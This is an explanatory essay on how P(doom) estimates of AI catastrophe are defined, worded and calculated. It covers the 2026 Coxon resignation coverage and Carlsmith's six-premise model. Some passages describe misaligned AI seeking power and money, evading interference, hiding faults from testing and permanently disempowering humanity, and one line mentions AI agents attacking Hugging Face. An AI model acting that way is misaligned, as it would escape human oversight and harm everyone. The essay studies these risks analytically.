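# The "non-zero" chance that advanced AI turns out badly: how the estimates are made, worded and disputed

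## What bad outcomes do these probabilities refer to?

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could have achieved. Published figures run from well under 1% to above 99%. Most of them concern future systems, either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across most intellectual work, or superintelligence, which would far exceed them at nearly all of it. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, a guide for general readers from September 2026, some people use "doom" to mean only extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Because these definitions differ, two people can both say 10% while disagreeing about the risk, or give figures as far apart as 2%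 and 25% while holding the same view.

The term began in the late 2000s as an inside joke among rationalists, an online community interested in clear reasoning, according to Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*. The earliest known use seems to be a 2009 comment by the programmer Tim Tyler on LessWrong, the community's main forum. The term spread in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and several eminent researchers began to warn publicly of AI's dangers. It reached a far wider audience in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), millions of people then learned that leading AI researchers routinely calculate the risk of human extinction.

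### Four terms from probability

A *credence* is a degree of belief, written as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). If a commuter would pay up to 70 cents for a slip of paper worth a dollar if her train is late, her credence that it will be late is 0.7, or 70%. She can hold that credence without having counted late trains. P(doom) estimates are also credences, and people make them without a record of past AI catastrophes to count.

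A *conditional probability* is the probability of one event on the assumption that another has happened. Suppose there is a 10% chance of snow tomorrow and, if it snows, an 80% chance that the organisers cancel a football match. The chance that it snows and the match is cancelled is 0.10 × 0.80, or 8%. A listener who misses the word "if" will think this chance is 80%, which is ten times too high.

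An estimate's *time horizon* is the period within which the event must happen to count. A house with a 1% chance of flooding each year has about a 26% chance of flooding at least once in thirty years, if each year's flooding is independent of the others (1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.26).

*Expected value* is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A raffle ticket with one chance in a hundred of winning $500 has an expected value of $5, although its holder receives either $500 or nothing.

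### Extinction, collapse and loss of control

Extinction is the narrowest and plainest of these outcomes. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) quotes the one-sentence statement that hundreds of AI researchers signed in 2023. The signatories asked the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and they mentioned no other outcome.

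Most writers on the subject use the wider idea of existential catastrophe, which they define by whether humanity can recover. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic if it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but still allows humanity to recover. One of their examples is the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe. They call a risk existential only if humanity could never regain its full potential, and for AI they list extinction, permanent disempowerment and a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. This definition would be hard to apply during a disaster, because the people living through it could not be sure whether it was permanent.

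Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, sort the outcomes with more care. Their method is a failure-mode analysis: they trace the steps by which an initial failure could grow into a disaster and ask which barriers would have to give way at each step. They estimate no probabilities. They separate three endpoints:

- **Human extinction.** No living members of *Homo sapiens* remain.
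- **Irreversible collapse of civilisation.** People may survive, but they have permanently lost the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilisation.
- **Permanent disempowerment.** Humanity has lost meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation, along with any realistic means of getting it back.

Civilization could collapse without humanity going extinct. If AI-run attacks brought down power grids, payment systems and food distribution on every continent, and governments fell apart, billions might die. But people live in scattered places and depend on infrastructure to very different degrees, and some ways of adapting, such as subsistence farming, would outlast modern institutions. Anyone who argues that such a disaster would lead to extinction must therefore explain what else would kill all the survivors. Extinction could also happen without a collapse first, so evidence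 for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

A collapse could leave societies poor and broken for centuries and still be reversible, so irreversibility has to be argued for separately. Sienicki and Sienicki would not count a collapse as existential if societies could still rebuild. Grey and Segerie, citing earlier work by Rodriguez, say that a collapse with no recovery is possible but extremely improbable. If they are right, someone who widens "doom" from extinction to include irreversible collapse should hardly change their estimate, though adding disempowerment could change it a great deal.

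The arithmetic shows why. Let C stand for a civilisation-scale catastrophe that AI brings about, and E for the arrival of at least one of the three endpoints. Let Q be the probability that humanity avoids all three endpoints, given that the catastrophe has happened. Sienicki and Sienicki then write, in effect:

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

In an invented example, someone thinks the catastrophe is 20% likely and that humanity has a 90% chance of avoiding every endpoint after it. The first part of the sum is then 0.20 × 0.10, or 2%. If they also see a 5% chance that people lose control gradually, without any such catastrophe, the total is 7%. The same person could truthfully report a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe and a 7% chance of an existential one, and most of that 7% would come from gradual loss of control.

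Sienicki and Sienicki describe one way people could gradually lose control. People and institutions hand decisions to automated systems because the systems seem more capable or reliable. Each transfer may be sensible on its own, but together they weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions and change course. Eventually, officials keep their formal authority but can no longer affect much, though people might still be numerous and well off. The outcome becomes existential when people can no longer take decisions back. Delegation by itself is not disempowerment, since people routinely delegate decisions and later reclaim them.

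Extinction and disempowerment also overlap, because an extinct humanity has no influence. If someone gives 3% to extinction and 8% to disempowerment, her probability that at least one of them happens is between 8% and 11%, depending on how much of the 3% is already included in the 8%.

Lasting tyranny is hard to classify in this scheme. A dictator who used AI to make his rule unshakeable would still be human, so in one sense humanity would have kept control, though almost no one would have any. Sienicki and Sienicki do not specify how influence must be spread among people for "meaningful agency" to exist. Some speakers will count such a regime as disempowerment, some will treat it as a separate outcome, and some, who have only rogue AI in mind, will leave it out.

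People also disagree about what counts as "lasting". A commenter on *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model*, a post about the AI safety researcher's estimates, imagines a thousand years under a tyrant, after which humanity gets another chance at a good future. The commenter would not call this future irreversibly ruined, because in the very long run it would probably still turn out well. By that standard, the thousand years of misery would add nothing to P(doom), although most people asked about AI "going badly" would surely count them.

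### Surviving with far less than was possible

Humanity might also avoid every outcome described so far and still end up with a future much poorer than the one it could have had. The Scottish philosopher William MacAskill has made this possibility the subject of a series of essays. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, distinguishes Surviving, the chance of avoiding a near-term catastrophe such as extinction or permanent disempowerment, from Flourishing, the quality of the future if we do avoid it. MacAskill and Trammell (2025), in *The basic case for better futures*, approximate the expected value of the future as the product of the two:

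expected value ≈ S × F

In the full text, which MacAskill (2026) reposted as *Supplement*, extinction of all Earth-originating life has the value 0 and a "best feasible" future has the value 1. Only one possible future in ten thousand would be better than the "best feasible" one.

MacAskill's illustration sets S at 80% and F at 10%, which gives an expected value of 0.08. Removing all risk of catastrophe and changing nothing else would raise the value to 1.0 × 0.10 = 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Leaving the risk unchanged but making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 0.80 × 1.0 = 0.80, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large. On these numbers, raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk. In a comment under *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill explained that the 20% chance of not surviving includes extinction and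 anything else that locks humanity into a future of near-zero value, and that his own figure is a little lower.

MacAskill and Trammell add an argument from conditional probability. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. If someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, the world is 95% likely to be the badly run one, because catastrophes are much more likely there. The saved future is then worth an average of 1.9% of the best future, whereas a naive calculation would use 10%.

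All of this depends on F being low. MacAskill and Trammell's ratio falls from 36 to 1.9 if S is 65% and F is 50%. The same formula gives about 0.4 if S is 80% and F is 90%, which makes catastrophe the larger loss.

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) defend the low figure against the "easy eutopia" view that a wide range of futures would be nearly as good as possible. They argue that even a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people, with no wars, a restored natural world and little animal suffering, could fall far short of the best possible future. It might be tiny compared with what a civilisation spread over a galaxy could achieve. It might mistreat digital minds, if those minds can be wronged, or rest on a mistaken idea of what makes a life go well. They treat value as the product of many such factors, so five factors at 60% each would give less than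 8% of the possible value.

They concede that their view is not intuitively obvious. They define the value of a future by the gambles one ought to accept in exchange for it. If they are right, we should prefer a 60–40 gamble between eutopia and extinction to being certain of getting many of the futures that look wonderful. Plenty of people would refuse that gamble. Anyone who refuses it on reflection has a higher F than they do, so the 10% is as much a moral judgement as a forecast.

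The main objection, and the strongest in MacAskill's opinion, is that people may not be able to do much about Flourishing. Most people already want to avoid dying, which helps efforts to reduce the risk of death, but MacAskill and Trammell see no comparable demand for, say, using other solar systems wisely. Laboratories can fund safety research on their own, but rules on AI rights or the ownership of space would need governments to agree. Work on Flourishing may also take years to produce results, and superintelligence might arrive first. MacAskill and Trammell reply that so few people have tried this work that nobody should be confident it will fail. MacAskill concludes only that the two kinds of work are roughly comparable.

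That objection concerns what people should work on and doesn't dispute the claim about where value is lost. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* does dispute it. Drawing on the philosopher Karl Popper, the essay argues that nobody can rank possible futures without assuming they know what people will discover and come to value, which only those future people will know. This is a reason to doubt precise figures like 10%. It is a weaker objection to the more modest claim that a comfortable future could contain a serious wrong that its inhabitants don't notice. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that this happened in past societies with slavery.

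The essays expose a gap in the usual definition of P(doom). A future stuck for ever at 10% of what was possible sounds like a permanent and drastic loss, and so like an existential catastrophe, but MacAskill and Trammell reserve that term for futures within 0.1 percentage points of zero. If surviving futures average 10% of the value of the best, and none is worse than extinction, then at most one in five can reach half the value of the best. MacAskill's illustrative numbers therefore give a P(doom) of 20% under his own definition, but at least 84% if every future below the halfway mark counts as doom.

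### One person with three numbers

Three interviewers question a hypothetical respondent, Nadia, on the same afternoon. The first asks for the chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years, and she says 2%. The second asks for the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment this century, and she says 10%. The third asks how likely it is that things go very badly if someone builds superintelligence, and she says 25%. She takes the third question to be about this century too, and "very badly" to include lasting tyranny and irreversible collapse.

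Her beliefs are easiest to see as 100 equally likely ways in which the century could go:

| What happens this century | Out of 100 | Answers that count it |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence, then extinction within ten years from now | 2 | 2%, 10% and 25% |
| Superintelligence, then extinction later in the century | 2 | 10% and 25% |
| Superintelligence, and people survive but permanently lose control | 6 | 10% and 25% |
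| Superintelligence, then lasting human tyranny or irreversible collapse | 5 | 25% only |
| Superintelligence, and nothing of this kind | 45 | none |
| No superintelligence, and no such outcome from AI | 40 | none |

Nadia's views were the same in every interview, but the questions differed. The 2% is the top row alone, and the 10% adds the next two rows (2 + 2 + 6). For the 25%, she considers only the 60 cases out of 100 that have superintelligence, 15 of which go very badly. Without the "if" in the interviewer's question, she would have said 15%.

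Her answers imply that she thinks superintelligence is at least 40% likely this century. She believes that only superintelligence could cause extinction or disempowerment through AI, so all 10 of those cases must be among the ones where someone builds it and things go very badly. Those make up a quarter of all cases with superintelligence, so its probability must be at least 40% (0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10). If she put that probability at 20%, her answers would conflict. If she became certain that superintelligence was coming, but judged it exactly as dangerous as before, her unconditional chance of a very bad century would rise from 15% to 25%.

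Real estimates have the same structure. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* sets out the figures that Christiano published in 2023. He gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the building of powerful AI, made up of 11 points for an AI takeover and 9 for other causes, such as more destructive war. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, which includes takeovers that most humans survive. He also gave a 46% chance that humanity has "somehow irreversibly messed up our future" within those ten years. Takeover and the deaths from other causes account for 31 of the 46 points, leaving 15 for futures ruined in some other way. A journalist could accurately report 20%, 22% or 46% as Christiano's P(doom).

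## What does it tell us to say that the chance is not zero?

Christiano's figures differ because they are estimates for different questions, but each is a specific number. Many people who speak publicly about AI risk say only that the chance is "not zero". Taken literally, this rules out only a chance of exactly zero, so it is true whether the chance is one in a billion or 90%.

### Cromwell's rule

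Statisticians have good reason to give almost nothing a probability of zero. The British statistician Dennis Lindley named this principle Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's 1650 appeal to the Church of Scotland to think it possible that they were mistaken. According to Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law*, a page from a Cambridge University programme on risk, nobody should give an event a probability of 0 unless it is logically false, or a probability of 1 unless it is logically true. A square circle can therefore be given zero, but in a passage reproduced in Statistics How To's *Cromwell's Rule*, Lindley suggests leaving a chance of perhaps one in a million that the moon is made of green cheese.

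The reason lies in Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a credence when new evidence arrives. Lindley (1980), in *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, thought it perhaps the most important rule for understanding the real world. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E, it runs:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × (1 − P(H))]

Here P(H) is the credence before the evidence and P(H | E) is the credence after it. If P(H) is 0, the numerator is 0, so P(H | E) is also 0, however strong the evidence. If P(H) is 1, P(H | E) is always 1.

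Suppose astronauts bring back samples of the moon, and a test is a thousand times more likely to read "cheese" if the moon is made of cheese than if it isn't. Someone who starts out giving cheese a probability of zero stays at zero however many tests come back positive. Someone who starts at one in a million moves to about 0.1% after the first positive test, 50% after the second and 99.9% after the third, provided the tests don't share a fault.

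The same goes for AI. A sceptic who puts the chance of extinction at one in a million can still revise that estimate after accidents and near misses, but no such evidence can change an estimate of zero. The rule applies to pessimists too. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has put his P(doom) at 99.99%, according to Axios, which leaves a one in ten thousand chance of a better outcome that good news could still raise.

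But Cromwell's rule doesn't specify how large a chance is, and it applies to good outcomes as well as bad ones. The chance that AI will cure every disease is not zero either, and neither is the chance that humanity will die of something AI could have prevented. Saying only that the chance of a bad outcome is not zero therefore gives no reason to build AI or to stop.

Lindley compares a credence to the share of white balls in an urn of black and white ones. Someone who says the chance is "not zero" tells us that the urn contains a white ball, but not whether it also contains nine black balls or a billion. To judge how large the chance is, we need a number, a bound such as "at least 1%", a comparison with a more familiar risk, or at least a word like "non-negligible".

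### Speakers who decline to give a number

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has called the risk "non-zero" in more than one interview. *Hard Fork*, a technology podcast, asked him for his P(doom). *Notes on Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Demis Hassabis* paraphrases him as saying that it was nonsense to put a probability on something that experts like Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree about so completely, but that he knew the risk was non-zero and worth researching before AGI arrived.

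Hassabis gave a fuller answer in 2025, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him for the probability that human civilisation destroys itself. Fridman did not mention AI or a date, and Hassabis answered a different question, about how capable and controllable AI will turn out to be. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, he says that he has no P(doom) number because a number "would imply a level of precision that is not there". He calls the risk "definitely non-zero" and "probably non-negligible", and says that alone is sobering.

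His colleague Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, said much the same in August 2026. She had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, and *Fortune* asked her how likely extinction was. She replied, "It's not zero," and said anything beyond that would be guessing (Royle, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*). She also would not endorse Elon Musk's prediction that money won't matter by 2036.

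There is a decent defence of not giving a number. A figure such as 10% looks like a measurement, so listeners may trust it as one. Someone who has only a vague sense of danger can avoid misleading them by describing it without a number.

The problem with saying the chance is "not zero" is that no outcome could prove it wrong. It is consistent with both a catastrophe and a thousand peaceful years. Lindley describes a scoring method, due to the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, that penalises forecasters based on the probability x they give an event. The penalty is (1 − x)² if the event happens and x² if it does not. A forecaster who says 10% loses 0.81 points if the event happens and 0.01 if it does not, and these penalties are reversed for a forecaster who says 90%. The method can't penalise "not zero" because the phrase gives no value for x.

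Saying that the chance is "non-zero" also commits the speaker to very little, because it covers both a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction and a 10% chance. Counting only the eight billion or so people alive today, the first means eight expected deaths and the second means 800 million. A government would treat these as different problems. Hassabis goes on to conclude that the world probably needs ten times as much work on defining and addressing the risks. He needs more than a "non-zero" chance to support that conclusion, which depends on the chance being "non-negligible" and on how much is at stake.

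A speaker who wants to avoid false precision can still give a range. Hassabis does this for other questions. In December 2025 he said that AGI was perhaps five to ten years away and would probably need one or two more big breakthroughs, according to Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025). Few listeners would mistake that for a measurement, yet events could prove it wrong. He might reply that he has decades of experience with the pace of AI research and none with AI catastrophes. That would justify a very wide range, but even that would be more informative than "not zero".

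Sceptics can also use the phrase, arguing that everything carries some risk, so a non-zero chance is no reason to single out AI. LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs and one of the best-known sceptics, considers any estimate a wild guess but, Axios reports, thinks doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". This comparison contains no number either, but it is more informative than anything Ibrahim said, because a listener who puts the chance of nuclear holocaust at 1% can place LeCun's estimate of doom well below 1% on the same scale.

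### How listeners turn words into numbers

In ordinary conversation, "not zero" conveys more than its literal meaning. People don't usually mention a chance they consider too small to matter, so a speaker who says that the chance of AI turning out badly is not zero seems to mean that it is worth worrying about. Psychologists' experiments on how large a chance listeners imagine have mostly used other phrases and other subjects, but the results are suggestive.

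The best-known work concerns the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which defines "very likely" as a probability above 90% and "very unlikely" as one below 10%. David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por (2009) asked volunteers what probabilities they thought such words conveyed in sentences from the panel's reports. The volunteers often read "very likely" as well below 90% and "very unlikely" as well above 10%. Giving them the panel's definitions did not eliminate these misreadings, but printing the numerical range beside the word in the sentence worked better. Budescu and other colleagues later found a similar pattern in two dozen countries. "Not zero" has no official definition, so readers have even less guidance about what probability it conveys.

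Karl Halvor Teigen and Petra Filkuková (2013) studied how people use and understand "can", as in "this battery can last eight hours". When people saw how long a batch of batteries had lasted, they tended to use "can" for the top of the range, which few batteries reached. Yet people who read that something "can" happen tended to think it fairly probable. A speaker may therefore use "can" or "could" for an extreme possibility while the audience takes it to be fairly likely. Many warnings about AI, which say that it "could" kill everyone, may be misunderstood in this way.

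Even when listeners know the exact probability, they may not act in proportion to it. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, which they published in 1979, describes how people choose between gambles. They proposed that people multiply the value of each outcome by a decision weight, which differs from its probability. In their 1992 version of the theory, the weight for a loss of probability p is:

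w(p) = p^0.69 / [p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69]^(1/0.69)

This formula gives a 1% chance of loss a weight of about 4%, and a 10% chance a weight of about 17%. Raising the risk from zero to 1% adds about four points of weight, whereas raising it from 50% to 51% adds about 0.6 of a point. "Not zero" describes only the step away from zero, which has an outsized effect on the weight.

Kahneman and Tversky fitted this curve to choices about modest sums of money with stated odds, so it may not describe how people respond to a risk of extinction. They also observed that people sometimes ignore very unlikely events altogether. Someone who hears "not zero" has no stated odds to weigh, and may dismiss the risk or panic.

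### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

Both reactions appeared in September 2026. On the 8th, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. In the posts, which Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...".

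Coxon gave no probability, but he said that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express more fear in private. If he is right, some people who publicly say the risk is "not zero" may privately put it much higher.

He also tried to explain why people who believe this keep building advanced AI. He thought many at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake, while people at Anthropic had, but believed nobody else would act responsibly and so felt they had to build it first. He urged researchers at the companies to call for different conditions, and said that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

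Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, supported him within a day. (Alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what their makers intend.) Hubinger wrote that he and his colleagues really did believe AI could kill all humans, and that he personally put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He considered the risk from present models low, but worried about superintelligence emerging as AI systems build ever better AI systems. Coxon made the same distinction on CNN, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, saying that current models are not intelligent enough to outsmart humanity.

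Coxon's post passed 150 million views, and other researchers joined in. Samuel Marks, also of Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned (Constantin, 2026, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*). Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop".

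Hubinger's claim included a probability and a deadline, and both became less precise as journalists repeated it. Axios opened its guide for general readers by saying that researchers had "publicly acknowledged" a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity in the next decade. That is true, but it leaves out Hubinger's figure of "more than 10%", and without a figure the same could be said of almost any possibility, however remote. "Acknowledged", on the other hand, overstates the claim by presenting one man's opinion as a fact that he had finally admitted.

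The summary at the top of Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* puts the catastrophe in "this decade", which is Coxon's deadline. Hubinger's "next decade" runs to 2036, as the article itself correctly reports. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* puts the probability before the word "could", so read literally it means a more than 10% chance that AI becomes able to kill everyone. Someone could be nearly certain that AI will have that ability and still think it very unlikely that AI will use it.

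The coverage also brought older estimates, including Hinton's, to a new audience. Hinton, a Nobel laureate often called the godfather of AI, has put the chance of extinction at 10–20%. He also told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess" from gut feeling. Together, his two statements convey a rough size without claiming precision, which Hassabis doubts a number can do, but unfortunately people usually quote the estimate without the caveat.

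A year earlier, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that he hated the term P(doom) but saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" and a 75% chance of their going "really, really well". These add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a mediocre future, so he was probably speaking loosely. Royle explains his "future" as "our existence", which turns an unspecified bad outcome into extinction.

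| Person | Stated chance | Event and period |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.99% | P(doom), no period |
| Dario Amodei | 25% (elsewhere 10–25%) | Things go "really, really badly", no period |
| Elon Musk | As high as 20% | P(doom), no period |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | Human extinction; within three decades, according to Royle |
| Evan Hubinger | More than 10% | AI kills all humans within the next decade |
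| Yann LeCun | No number | Doom is much less likely than nuclear holocaust |
| Demis Hassabis | "Non-zero", "probably non-negligible" | "P-Doom scenarios", no period |
| Lila Ibrahim | "Not zero" | Human extinction, no period |

Only Hinton and Hubinger specify both a definite event and a date. People outside the field understand even their numbers differently from researchers. Axios notes that a researcher may say 10% to express enormous uncertainty, while a passenger told that an aeroplane had a 10% chance of crashing would not board.

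### Are the warnings a form of marketing?

Coxon had insisted that this was "not a marketing stunt", but many people suspected one because Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, said the posts shocked her but that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing", as International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds AI* reports.

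Serazio (2026) makes the mildest version of the charge in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, arguing that a sincere warning can still advertise the technology, even if the person giving it doesn't intend that. Companies that hope for trillion-dollar valuations need investors to believe that their technology is extraordinarily powerful, and a warning that it could end civilisation suggests that it is. Serazio jokes that a machine capable of that can surely manage your work emails.

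Richard Seymour is harsher in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), where he argues that insiders who warn of extinction are really telling the world that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. He also thinks the fantasy distracts from the damage AI is already doing. According to the Los Angeles Times, other cynics suspect the big companies of inviting regulation to keep out smaller rivals.

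In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) considers all these stories clearly false. He points out that many researchers with no stake in the companies are just as worried, and that others gave up money to speak. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have become his to keep. In 2013, Amodei was debating whether superintelligence might destroy humanity. Neither company existed then, and he did not work in the technology industry.

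Bayes' rule helps show what this evidence proves. Suppose a listener is 50% sure that an executive believes his own warnings. If the executive would issue them whether he believed them or not, hearing another one should leave the listener at 50%. The marketing charge is right to that extent, since a warning is weak evidence of sincerity when the speaker gives up nothing to make it and may profit from it. Now suppose a researcher is ten times more likely to give up his shares and sound the alarm if he believes what he says than if he doesn't. Once he has done so, a listener who began 50% sure of his sincerity should become about 91% sure.

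So Alexander's examples are strong evidence against deliberate deception, at least by the people he names. They aren't evidence against Serazio's claim, which could be true even if everyone is sincere. That claim needs evidence that investors pay more for a technology because it frightens them, but Serazio only explains why they might. LeCun doesn't fit the theory well. He also runs an AI company, which Alexander says is worth $3 billion, and he has attracted investors while telling people not to worry.

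Sincerity doesn't make an estimate accurate either. Coxon's sacrifice shows that he believes what he says, but a group of colleagues can all believe something false. In a discussion that 凤凰网's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026) relays in Chinese, Anthony Ha, an editor at the technology site TechCrunch, credited Coxon with making a professional sacrifice but still thought that "more than 10%" was a subjective figure with no calculation behind it that anyone could check.

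His colleague Kirsten Korosec suspected that frightening stories about AI work as an unintended boast, and that markets may now reward danger as a sign of technical leadership. Sean O'Kane was less sure. Recent incidents, such as the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, suggested to him that AI companies do not fully understand their own models, which they would have little reason to advertise. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence is hard to read as a sales pitch for the same reason. O'Kane joked that Anthropic's lawyers must be working out how to warn investors that the company's technology might destroy humanity, with a material adverse effect on the business.

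## How do people calculate a probability of AI catastrophe?

Anthony Ha complained that "more than 10%" had no calculation behind it that anyone could check. Some other people do publish their calculations. Most of them split the path to catastrophe into steps and multiply the probabilities of the steps. Others start from how often comparable things have happened, or run a simulation on many people's guesses. The arithmetic is easy to repeat, but modest changes to the inputs, or to the way of averaging them, can change the result tenfold.

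### Multiplying the steps of an argument

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) contains the best-known calculation of this kind. Carlsmith, then a research analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, considers only one sort of disaster, in which people lose control of AI systems that seek power. The worry is that almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, more computing power and less interference, so a system with the wrong goal might try to take money and computing power from people and stop them from interfering, even if it wasn't designed to harm them.

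The systems he has in mind outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand what gaining power over people would do for those plans. He calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". In his argument, a misaligned system is one that would seek power in ways its makers did not intend, because something is wrong with its objectives. He then gives a probability to each of six premises about the period up to 2070:

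1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems: 65%.
2. There are strong incentives to build them: 80%.
3. It is much harder to build aligned systems than misaligned ones that still look attractive enough to use: 40%.
4. Some misaligned systems, once in use, seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity: 40%.
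6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

Every figure after the first is conditional on all the earlier premises, so he can multiply them:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%

The two premises at 40% lower the total most. On the third, he expects it to be very hard to build a system that would not seek power under any circumstances. But developers may only need one that behaves well in the circumstances it actually encounters, and he is much less sure how hard that is. Testing should also expose many faults before release, unless the system hides them. On the fifth, he notes that $1 trillion in damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is far short of humans losing control everywhere.

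In a May 2022 note, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% without giving new figures for the premises. Several changes to his original figures would bring the estimate to about 10%. Doubling premise 5 to 80% gives 10.3%, and treating the first two premises as certain gives 9.9%, if the other figures stay the same.

The result depends heavily on the probability given to each premise. Six premises at 90% each give 53%, six at 80% give 26%, and six at 60% give just under 5%. Few people could say whether they are 60% or 80% sure of a claim about 2070, but that difference changes the result more than fivefold. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for his own premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also says that his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and asks readers to hold the numbers "very lightly".

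### The same premises with other people's numbers

Nate Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), he praises the report but thinks its 5% estimate is far too low. His own quick figures for the six premises multiply to about 69%, and he gets 77% for a three-premise version of the argument.

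In 2023 Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked a group of superforecasters to estimate the probability of each premise. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-term questions. Open Philanthropy paid for the work. The table shows the group's median estimate for each premise.

| Premise | Superforecasters | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are possible and affordable | 80% | 65% | 85% |
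| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 90% | 80% | 100% |
| 3. Alignment is much harder | 58% | 40% | 90% |
| 4. More than $1 trillion of damage | 25% | 65% | 95% |
| 5. Nearly all of humanity disempowered | 5% | 40% | 95% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 40% | 95% | 100% |
| All six multiplied | 0.2% | 5% | 69% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises, and their answers on those alone would have doubled his estimate. Their doubts were about what would happen once a misaligned system was in use. Their largest disagreement with Soares was over whether $1 trillion of damage would grow into the loss of human control, which they gave a 5% chance and he gave 95%.

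Soares has two reasons for his figure. He thinks very few AI failures would be big enough to cost a trillion dollars and still small enough to survive, because a slightly more capable system could do vastly more harm. He also doubts that people would learn from a failure they did survive. He says Covid was a $10 trillion warning about pandemics, and governments still have not stopped research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found that example fairly compelling. But in replies printed alongside Soares's criticisms, he pointed to the backlash against nuclear power after much smaller disasters at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. If a rogue AI killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, he would expect research bans and intense cooperation between governments.

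Premise 6 is partly a moral question, since it depends on how good a future run by AI systems would be. Someone who counts permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe by definition would replace the superforecasters' 40% with 100%, which raises their product to 0.5%. When asked how likely it was that all six premises were true, the superforecasters answered 1%, five times the product of their medians. Some difference is normal, because the median of a group's products need not equal the product of its medians. But a gap that large is also consistent with the suspicion that chains of premises lower estimates.

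### Do long chains make the answer too low?

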